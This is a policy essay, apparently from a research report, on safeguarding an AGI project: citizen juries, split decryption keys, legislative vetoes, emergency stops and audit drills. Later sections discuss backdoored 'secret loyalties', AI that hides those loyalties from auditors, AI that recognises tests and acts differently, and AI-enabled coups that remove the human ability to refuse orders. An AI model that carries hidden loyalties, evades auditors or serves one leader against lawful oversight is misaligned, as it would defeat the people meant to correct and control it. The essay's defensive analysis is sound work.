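*Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) describes a method that makes the selected panel harder to predict. LEXIMIN and similar algorithms choose among only a few panels, whereas this method makes every panel that meets the quotas equally likely. Drawing panels at random until one meets the quotas would have the same effect but take far too long. The method worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems. Volunteers' chances of selection are less equal than under LEXIMIN, although a variant of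 the method can correct this. For AGI keyholders, making bribery harder probably matters more than giving every volunteer an equal chance.

If a captor's supporters volunteer in large numbers, a selection algorithm can correct for this only if its quotas cover political loyalty. Suppose 20 per cent of the public supports the captor, and supporters accept invitations three times as often as others. They will then make up 43 per cent of the pool, and the chance of at least nine supporters on a jury of twelve will rise from 1 in 16,000 to about 1 in 40. Bagg's compulsory service avoids this problem, provided the court rarely excuses anyone.

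Some jurors will fall ill or drop out. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) is about how to choose their replacements. An AGI project should draw the alternates together with the jury, for the same reason it should appoint a deputy along with each keyholder.

### The bags of Florence and the juries of Athens

In the fifteenth century, the republic of Florence drew the nine members of its government from bags of names every two months. In September 1434 the draw happened to produce a government friendly to the banker Cosimo de' Medici, and it called him home from the exile his rivals had sent him into a year earlier.

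The Medici then relied on the *accoppiatori*, the officials who filled the bags, to put in only a few names for each post, nearly all of them acceptable to the family. The republic kept holding draws, and the Medici dominated it for most of the next sixty years.

In an AGI project, loyalists could rig the selection of keyholders through the address list, the pool of volunteers, the quotas, the rules for excusing people or the software. A live draw would not show whether they had already filtered the pool. An independent court or electoral commission should control each of these steps, and outsiders should be able to rerun the software.

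Athens had more success. In the fourth century BC, it chose most officials by lot, usually for a year, and few could hold the same post twice. Citizens could challenge new officials before they took office, and auditors examined officials when they left. Bagg notes that randomly chosen citizens carried out some of these audits. But the Athenians elected their generals, who could serve year after year, because they thought war needed skill. Only adult male citizens could take part, which excluded most of the population.

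Athens also used the lot to guard against bribery. Late in the fifth century BC, a general named Anytus reputedly bribed a jury to acquit him. The city later assigned jurors to courts by lot on the morning of the trial, so that a briber could not know in advance whom to pay. Jurors came from a pool of about 6,000, and a single jury often had 201 or 501 members.

AGI jurors would need more than a morning to prepare, but a project could brief 120 citizens for several weeks and draw the twelve voters on the last day. A captor would then have to bribe about 85 of the 120 to have an even chance of controlling at least nine of the twelve. If each of those 85 had only a 5 per cent chance of reporting the offer, the chance of at least one report would be 99 per cent. This protects the vote against bribery of individual jurors, but not against a misleading briefing that all 120 attend.

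### Competence, secrets and accountability

One objection to choosing keyholders by lot is that twelve people picked at random can't judge whether an AGI is safe. Trial juries decide complicated fraud cases, but a lawyer can show them what the defendant did with the money. Nobody can show citizens the intentions of an AI that may be hiding them, and experts may disagree. Citizens are better placed to decide how much risk is worth taking than to measure it.

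Secrecy is a more practical obstacle, because a full security clearance can take months and the executive usually decides who gets one. A president could then repeat the Florentine method by refusing clearance to unsympathetic citizens. American courts avoid this problem by not requiring clearance for jurors in trials that involve classified evidence. The judge instead tells them to keep what they learn secret. AGI jurors could likewise see the evidence in a secure room under a judge's supervision, but not receive copies of anything that would help someone build a weapon.

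Every citizens' body depends on the people who brief it. The political scientists Dimitri Landa and Ryan Pevnick argue that shorter terms make members rely even more on facilitators. Long terms have different dangers. *Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition With Jury-Based Deliberative Democracy* warns that members of a standing body might take bribes or change the rules for their own selection and pay. It instead proposes short-term juries of 500 to 1,000 people, who would choose among options put forward by elected legislators.

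Bagg's remedy is to have openly opposed advocates provide most of the information, so that jurors know whose interests each speaker serves. In an AGI case, the advocate against release would need the same access to the model as the project's staff in order to back up suspicions with evidence.

Vergne suggests that jury members use AI assistants to translate expert evidence and find hidden counter-arguments. This could make them less dependent on staff, but the assistants may be biased. Landemore cites an Economist investigation that found the values of 25 leading models were often more extreme than those of the average person in any of 88 countries. The jury should at least use several assistants from developers who have no stake in the decision.

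Landa and Pevnick also object that a politician who wants to be re-elected has a reason to serve the public, while a juror who goes home afterwards does not. The finding that Brazilian mayors misused more money in their final terms supports this. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero, who would replace elected legislatures with bodies chosen by lot, replies that elections hold politicians to account only if voters know what the politicians are doing. Usually voters don't know, although powerful interests do. Guerrero's reply is especially strong for AGI, where voters may not learn about a secret training run until years later. But it shows only that elections are a poor check, and jurors still need some other reason to behave well, such as the prospect of prison for taking a bribe.

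Cristina Lafont and Nadia Urbinati make a deeper objection in *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024). If a few randomly chosen people make the laws, everyone else must obey decisions by people they did not choose and cannot remove. Even if those few resemble the public, the public has not authorized them to decide. This is a convincing argument against replacing a legislature with a lottery. It is weaker against a jury that can only withhold one of several keys, since such a jury can't impose a policy on anyone. Its refusal could still delay a medicine that would save many lives, though, and voters could not remove the jurors responsible.

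### How long assemblies take and what becomes of their advice

According to the Institute for Government, a British think tank, citizens' assemblies usually meet over several weekends spread across a few months.

| Assembly | Members chosen by lot | Time taken | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, voting system, 2004 | 160 | About 11 months | 57.7% of voters backed its proposal, short of the 60% required |
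| Ireland, abortion, 2016–17 | 99 | Five weekends over five months | Voters legalised abortion in 2018 |
| France, climate, 2019–20 | 150 | Seven weekends over nearly nine months | Government and parliament adopted some proposals and weakened or rejected others |
| European Union, democratic resilience, 2026 | About 150 | Three months | The European Commission received 23 recommendations |

Ireland's assembly is the best-known success, but it only made recommendations. The government was free to reject them, and the constitutional change needed a vote in parliament and a referendum.

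The French case shows that people can disagree widely about whether a government has followed citizens' advice. President Macron promised to pass on the convention's proposals "without filter", then rejected three of the 149. Vergne says that more than 60 per cent of them have become policy, but in early 2021 the members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. Such figures depend on whether a weakened proposal counts as adopted, and a captured AGI board could exploit the same ambiguity.

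The assemblies on AI have had even less power. In Switzerland, 40 citizens produced 20 proposals that emphasized privacy, transparency and human control. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* calls the result a "compass" for policymakers, who need not follow it. In Ireland, an assembly on AI policy and ethics is one of 85 recommendations in a parliamentary committee's first interim report, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*. The European panel of 2026 also discussed technology, though AI was not its main subject. AiSeek's *Citizens’ panel delivers 23 recommendations on democratic resilience* (2026) reports that the panel's proposals will inform the Commission's work.

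AI companies have run faster public consultations. Landemore describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans in 2023 and trained a model on them. That model was less biased in some areas than the version trained on the company's own principles. In 2025 an AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 of Anthropic's users in one week. Yet a small internal team wrote the new constitution that the company published in January 2026, with help from some outside experts and the model itself, and nothing obliged the company to consult the public again.

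At the pace METR measured, the tasks AI can complete would become about 80 per cent longer during a three-month assembly and about five times as long during one as long as the French convention. The tasks would become about 100 times as long over the two years that Frazier's Council would keep its constitutions in place. An assembly can set principles that survive such changes, but it would be unwise to act on its year-old approval of a particular model.

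### Questions for citizens and questions for specialists

Many AGI decisions can be divided as Xiyue suggests, with citizens judging values and specialists handling technical questions. The French convention, for example, started from a fixed target for cutting emissions and considered how to share the burden fairly.

| Subject | For citizens | For specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Release of weights | What risk to the public would the benefits justify? | How likely is serious misuse? |
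| New values for a model | What should it do when two values conflict? | Did the retraining work, or did someone plant a secret loyalty? |
| Military use | May it kill without a human decision? | How often does it mistake a civilian aircraft for a missile? |
| Emergency stop | Which services may officials interrupt, and for how long? | What has gone wrong, and which computers must stop? |

Citizens would have to answer their question about an emergency stop before an emergency arises. Even the person who proposed juries of 500 to 1,000 people doubts that anyone could select, assemble and brief them within days. The project could keep a trained jury on standby, but a captor would then have longer to identify its members.

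The division is less clean than the table suggests. Suppose citizens accept up to a 1 in 10,000 chance that releasing a model will cause a catastrophe. The project's own experts put the chance at 1 in 20,000, while outside reviewers put it at 1 in 500. The release would be within the citizens' limit if the experts' estimate were used, but not if the reviewers' were. Someone who wants to capture the decision could therefore do so by controlling the estimate, without bribing any jurors.

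The jury should therefore hear both groups of experts and decide whether the project has proved that the risk is below the limit. If the outside reviewers have a plausible case and the project can't answer it, the release should wait. This gives the jurors the kind of narrow question Bagg recommends, and it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to do something irreversible.

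## Making the checks binding and combining them

Suppose a citizens' jury refuses to release an AGI's weights, and the president orders the project's staff to release them anyway. A court can declare the order unlawful, and the legislature can cut off the project's money. But the release will go ahead unless the staff obey the court. Ratification, published votes, term limits, recall and juries all depend on people who will carry out a decision that a powerful leader dislikes.

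Engineers could build some of these checks into the system itself. If the legislature holds an essential part of the key that decrypts the AGI, a president who ignores the legislature's refusal still can't decrypt it.

### Giving a legislature part of the key

If the legislature were only an eighth keyholder, any five of the other seven could restore the secret without it. The dealer can prevent this by giving the legislature a number that is always needed. In the earlier example of Shamir's scheme, the secret was 7 and the arithmetic wrapped around after 10. The dealer could give the legislature a random number, say 4, and split the remaining 3 among seven keyholders so that any five can restore it. Those five would still need the legislature's 4 to get 7. Without it, all eleven possible secrets would remain equally likely. To include a jury as well, the dealer would use three numbers that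 add up to the secret, one for the legislature, one for the jury and one to split among the keyholders.

If one clerk keeps the legislature's number, a leader could get it through that clerk alone. Shamir's method can divide the number again among, say, five officers from different parties, so that any three can restore it after a recorded vote. Soldiers could force three officers to cooperate, though the officers might destroy their pieces first. Destroying three of the five pieces would lock the weights permanently, which might stop a coup but could also happen by accident.

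The machinery could enforce some other checks. The project's chips could reject any permit that was missing from the public record of votes, and renewing the shares could shut out a keyholder whom a court had removed. But a court would still have to decide whether a keyholder took a bribe or whether a military use is new, because chips can't determine either.

### Ways around the keys

A computer has to decrypt the weights before it can run the AI, and whoever controls the computer may then be able to copy them. The legislature could not prevent the use of that copy by withholding its part of the key. Sealed chips could keep the decrypted weights inside and require a new permit every month to keep running the AI, but they would have to resist tampering by a government with physical access to them.

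A new model is vulnerable even earlier, because training normally produces weights in readable form. Staff who obey one person could copy the weights before anyone encrypts them. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report that found that stopping a determined state from stealing weights may be impossible without government help. In a state-run project, the government providing that help might also be the one trying to steal the weights.

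Operators can also misuse a copy they have permission to run. The keys control whether the system runs but not what people ask it to do, so an operator with a permit to defend computer networks could use it to attack them.

A leader could also train a rival system outside the scheme. Forethought's draft treaty would require members to get approval for any training run above 10²⁷ operations, a limit the project could change as methods improved. That rule works only if other members can detect a secret run. The kill switches in the project's data centres would not affect a rival system elsewhere, and a government that seized one of those data centres might disconnect its switch.

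Tampering is easier to detect than copying. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar recommend hashing a model's weights immediately after training and storing the hash in several safe places. Regularly comparing it with a new hash of the weights would show whether anyone had changed them, but not whether someone had planted a secret loyalty during training.

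Davidson suggests a partial remedy in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Developers could deposit a copy of the weights in a secure place, where auditors could test it years later with better methods. Chips could check that the deposited model was the one running. The possibility of later discovery might deter a company executive, but probably not someone who expected to control the auditors by then. The deposited copy would also need its own keys.

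### What the cryptography announcement could affect

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name any algorithms or disclose their methods. They said the weaknesses do not affect the American post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers and use different mathematics.

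The statement doesn't discuss schemes for sharing keys, so the effects below are inferences.

| Part of the scheme | Could the weaknesses affect it? |
|---|---|
| Splitting the secret by Shamir's method | No. Too few shares contain no information about the secret |
| Encrypting the stored weights | Probably not, because this normally uses a different kind of cipher from those the new standards replace |
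| Sending shares over a network | Possibly. A thief who recorded the messages might now be able to read them |
| Signing votes, permits and software updates | Possibly. A thief might forge a keyholder's approval |
| Hashing sealed records | Probably not, because one of the unaffected standards relies on common hash functions |

Recorded messages are the most worrying case. An eavesdropper who had recorded a project's shares as they were sent over a vulnerable connection could work out the secret by reading five of them. It would then be too late to renew the shares, and the project would have to encrypt the weights again under a new secret.

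Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. An AGI project could use those standards from the start and also deliver its shares by hand.

For a stored backup, the project could apply Shamir's method to the weights themselves instead of relying on a cipher. Each share would be as large as the original file. For the 2.5-terabyte system in *AI 2027*, every keyholder would need a portable hard drive, and anyone with fewer than five drives would learn nothing about the weights. Collecting and reading the drives would take hours, which is acceptable for a backup. This protection seems worth the inconvenience because the AI behind the keys may be better at breaking ciphers than the people who chose them.

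### When nobody is left to refuse

Laws restrain leaders partly because soldiers and officials may refuse unlawful orders, as some South Korean commanders did in 2024. The Forethought report's main argument is that AI could remove this restraint. Even dictators need people to fight, administer the country and keep the economy running. If AI systems can do all of this and obey one leader, that leader can ignore a court without anyone's help.

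The report describes how this might happen without anyone planning a coup. During a confrontation with a rival country, officials hurry to buy robot soldiers. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority. Davidson told AXRP that current American law might allow robots that simply follow the president's instructions.

A leader might not need to control the whole army. Davidson thinks it could be enough if 10 per cent of military AI systems were secretly loyal to the leader and the other 90 per cent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Training military AI to stay neutral is therefore not a safe compromise.

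*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) similarly hypothesizes that conflict makes leaders more willing to give AI systems risky powers, but acknowledges that this still needs empirical testing. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war, and asks whether military AI can allow the kind of disobedience that human control allowed.

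A model's researchers and engineers are the people best placed to refuse an unlawful order to decrypt or retrain it, but AI companies are already trying to automate their work. An AGI project could therefore lose this human restraint long before robots can replace an army, which may still be some way off. The likelihood of an AI-enabled coup in the United States is uncertain, and Davidson calls a 10 per cent estimate "very made up".

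### Lawful AI, separate projects and open records

One response is to make the AI itself refuse illegal orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) explains that such agents would have legal duties without the full rights of a legal person. An essay in Lawfare applies the idea to government. It contrasts "AI henchmen" with law-following agents, which would have to refuse to commit serious breaches of constitutional and criminal law when doing high-stakes government work.

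The law is often least clear when a coup is under way. The president and the legislature may each claim to be acting lawfully, and a leader with powerful AI could prepare a convincing legal argument. Davidson suggests the AI could predict how Supreme Court judges would rule if they were acting in good faith, so that it would not follow a court that had joined the coup.

AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, raised the opposite worry, that AI might enforce the law too well. The United States began with an illegal rebellion, which an army of perfectly law-abiding machines might have prevented. Davidson accepted that even a careful version of the idea could lock in too much.

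An AGI project could avoid most of these disputes with a narrower rule. Its AI would refuse to alter the keys, plant loyalties in another model, or work without a valid permit. It would not have to decide who was the rightful president. But anyone able to retrain the AI could remove the rule, so retraining would still require the full threshold of keys.

Another response is to keep several AI developers independent of one another. Davidson told AXRP that two companies could audit each other's models for secret loyalties. One company's AI could control a military robot while the other's could shut the robot down, so a plotter would have to corrupt both.

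This is hard to reconcile with a single AGI project, and the Forethought report recommends avoiding one unless it is needed to reduce other risks. A central project could still hire two companies that share no code, staff or training data. That would protect the project well against a disloyal chief executive, but much less against a president with power over both companies.

Public research records would help outsiders notice a plot. The same report recommends that developers disclose what their models can do, what they trained the models to do and how they use their computing power. Auditors would see the training data, the code and its history of changes. The AI could also alert independent bodies if someone asked it to help with a coup.

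These records would force a plotter to deceive many more people. However, an AI much more capable than the auditors' tools might hide a loyalty even from someone with full access. The records are also useful only if someone who can stop the project reads them in time.

### How separate checks fail together

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, explains why adding more checks may achieve little if outsiders cannot judge the work being checked. Outsiders understand enough about the economy to judge a central bank's work, so each check on the bank can make up for a weakness in another. If the bank explains its decisions badly, for example, legislators can still question its leaders and governments can replace them.

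Rost then considers a superintelligent AI with a limited role in government. If people can't understand its reasoning, they can't judge its explanations, question it effectively or tell when it deserves to lose its powers. All three checks weaken together because they depend on people's ability to evaluate the AI.

The analysis is theoretical and concerns an AI that governs, not human keyholders. But the keyholders, legislators and jurors of an AGI project might all rely on one technical report, so a misleading report could mislead all of them at once. A second test team that caught half of the misleading reports would halve that risk, while another voting body using the same report would not reduce it.

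The second team would also need different AI tools. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), three companies accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces in 2025, so a fault in one company's models could affect many organisations at once. An AGI project's auditors could easily use the same model they were auditing.

### Emergency exceptions

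Any set of keys needs an exception for attacks that leave no time to vote. A leader can abuse that exception by prolonging an emergency or inventing one. In one of the Forethought report's scenarios, a head of state launches a cyberattack, blames a foreign power and uses the attack to justify emergency powers.

Israel's state of emergency, in force since 1948, shows how weak a time limit can be. Each declaration can last at most a year, but parliament keeps renewing it. One reason, according to Elem and Talmon, is that various other legal provisions may depend on the declaration. Ending the emergency would then mean replacing those provisions first, so renewal is easier.

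No ordinary permit for an AGI should depend on an emergency remaining in force. Renewing an emergency should also become harder each time. South Africa's constitution requires a majority of the National Assembly for the first extension of an emergency and 60 per cent for every later one. An AGI law could go further and forbid anyone to use emergency powers to release weights, retrain a model or change the key rules.

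### A complete design

The following design combines the checks for a project run by one democracy. It is an illustration, and nobody has tested it.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Keyholders | Seven, of whom five must approve; single seven-year terms, with one ending each year |
| Appointments | President three, courts two, governing party one, opposition one; each keyholder has a deputy |
| Permits | Last 30 days and name the model version, number of copies, tools and purpose |
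| Legislature | Three-fifths must approve a yearly ceiling on training runs, each new military use, any release of weights and any rule change; 60 days, or 14 for military use; silence means refusal |
| Citizens' jury | Nine of twelve must approve any release of weights or rule change, by secret ballot within 45 days |
| Emergency stop | Any keyholder or duty safety officer can stop a system for 24 hours; three keyholders or a simple majority of the legislature can extend this by 14 days at a time |
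| Testing | Two teams with separate tools, neither answering to the project's leader |
| Suspension | An inspector general or three keyholders can suspend a keyholder for 30 days; a court decides on removal within 90 |
| Records | Names and reasons within a day, except for secret military votes; full transcript to a cleared committee of the legislature within a week |

Sealed chips would enforce the permits, and the legislature and jury would hold essential parts of the key for decisions that need their approval. Splitting the legislature's two appointments between the parties limits the president's party to four friendly keyholders at the start, unless it also controls the courts or the opposition. If it filled both appointments, it could start with five.

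The design assumes a constitution that protects keyholders from dismissal. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the United States might need a constitutional amendment to adopt it.

**An emergency stop.** At two in the morning, a safety officer sees a model sending data to an unknown computer.

| Step | Who acts | Time | Route of capture still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the model | Duty safety officer | 5 minutes | Bypass: a stolen copy keeps running elsewhere |
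| Investigate | Inspector general and both test teams | 24 hours | Bribery or threats: someone alters the logs |
| Extend the stop | Three keyholders or the legislature | Before the 24 hours end | Loyal appointees: five of them refuse to extend it |
| Approve a restart | Five keyholders | Up to 14 days, unless extended again | Collusion: five restart a model they know is unsafe |

If nobody extends the stop, the model restarts under its existing permit, so a lone saboteur delays the project by about a day. If five keyholders are corrupt, the other two can't extend the stop and have to persuade the legislature to do it within 24 hours. Legislatures have acted that fast in obvious emergencies, but they may not see suspicious computer traffic as one.

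The project wants to do a training run with three times as much computing power as before, which is still below the legislature's yearly ceiling.

| Step | Who acts | Time | Route of capture still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the run | Project's leader | Day 0 | Bypass: the leader disguises one large run as several small ones |
| Test the current model and assess the plan | Both test teams | 14 days | Bribery: someone pays the testers to miss a danger |
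| Vote | Five of seven keyholders | 3 days | Loyal appointees, bribery or threats |
| Hear complaints before the start | Inspector general and court | 7 days | Collusion that leaves no evidence |
| Train, pausing for tests at each quarter | Project staff and both test teams | Length of the run | Bypass: an insider plants a secret loyalty |

Approval takes 24 days. At METR's rate, the tasks AI can complete would become about 16 per cent longer in that time. A run above the ceiling would also need the legislature's approval, and the whole process could take 84 days. The tasks would become about 70 per cent longer in that time.

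The vote is a weak point if the president already has four friendly keyholders, because only one of the other three has to give way. If each had a 20 per cent chance of doing so, at least one would give way about half the time. The legislature's ceiling limits how much damage such a vote could do.

**A secret request for military use.** The president wants to use the model to disable a rival's air defences.

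| Step | Who acts | Time | Route of capture still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a sealed request | President | Hour 0 | Bypass: the president describes a new use as an old one |
| Decide whether the use is new | Senior judge chosen by lot | 1 day | Bribery or threats against the judge |
| Approve a new use in closed session | Three-fifths of the legislature | 14 days | Loyalists: the president's party follows orders |
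| Approve a permit | Five of seven keyholders | 2 days | Bribery or threats that secrecy hides from the press |
| Carry out the operation | Military operators | Up to 30 days | Bypass: operators choose other targets |

The request would take 17 days, or three if the judge finds that the legislature has already approved this kind of use. The public would learn of the vote on the day it took place and receive a hash of the sealed record. A judge would decide each year whether to release the names and reasons.

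During an attack, the president could use the AI without a vote for 72 hours, but only for defences that the legislature had approved beforehand. Five keyholders could extend this once, for 14 days. After that, the legislature could extend it further, by a three-fifths vote the first time and a two-thirds vote each later time.

The last step of the military request is the most dangerous, because the operators already have a running system. The Forethought report tentatively suggests banning fully autonomous weapons from firing on citizens at home. It also suggests splitting command of these weapons among several people and fitting them with off-switches that don't depend on the AI's judgement. These measures would make it harder to turn a foreign operation into a coup, unless the leader could remove them first.

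### Drills and records

An outsider could judge the design by asking for the results of these tests:

- **Stop drills.** Every three months, without warning, a safety officer stops a live system. The project publishes the time from alarm to confirmed halt, including the slowest case.
- **Key trials.** Each year, the keyholders try to open a dummy file. All 21 possible groups of five should succeed with the legislature's part and fail without it. All 35 groups of four should fail either way.
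- **Planted loyalties.** An outside team trains harmless secret loyalties into test models, and the auditors look for them. Even if they find 20 out of 20, the true miss rate could be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.
- **Unlawful orders.** Investigators give staff and AI systems realistic illegal orders and publish how many refuse. A capable AI might recognise the test, so its refusals are weaker evidence than theirs.
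- **Fake bribes.** Investigators offer bribes to keyholders and publish how many report them.

Some records would be useful between drills:

- **Permits and electricity.** A public log lists every permit and its expiry date. Outsiders compare it with each data centre's electricity use, which could reveal a large unapproved run.
- **Fingerprints.** An outside body regularly checks that the running weights match the approved version.
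- **Refusals and emergencies.** The project publishes how many requests the keyholders refused and how many days it spent under emergency powers. If they have refused nothing in three years, someone should investigate.

The project's leader should not choose the dates, the testers or which results to publish.
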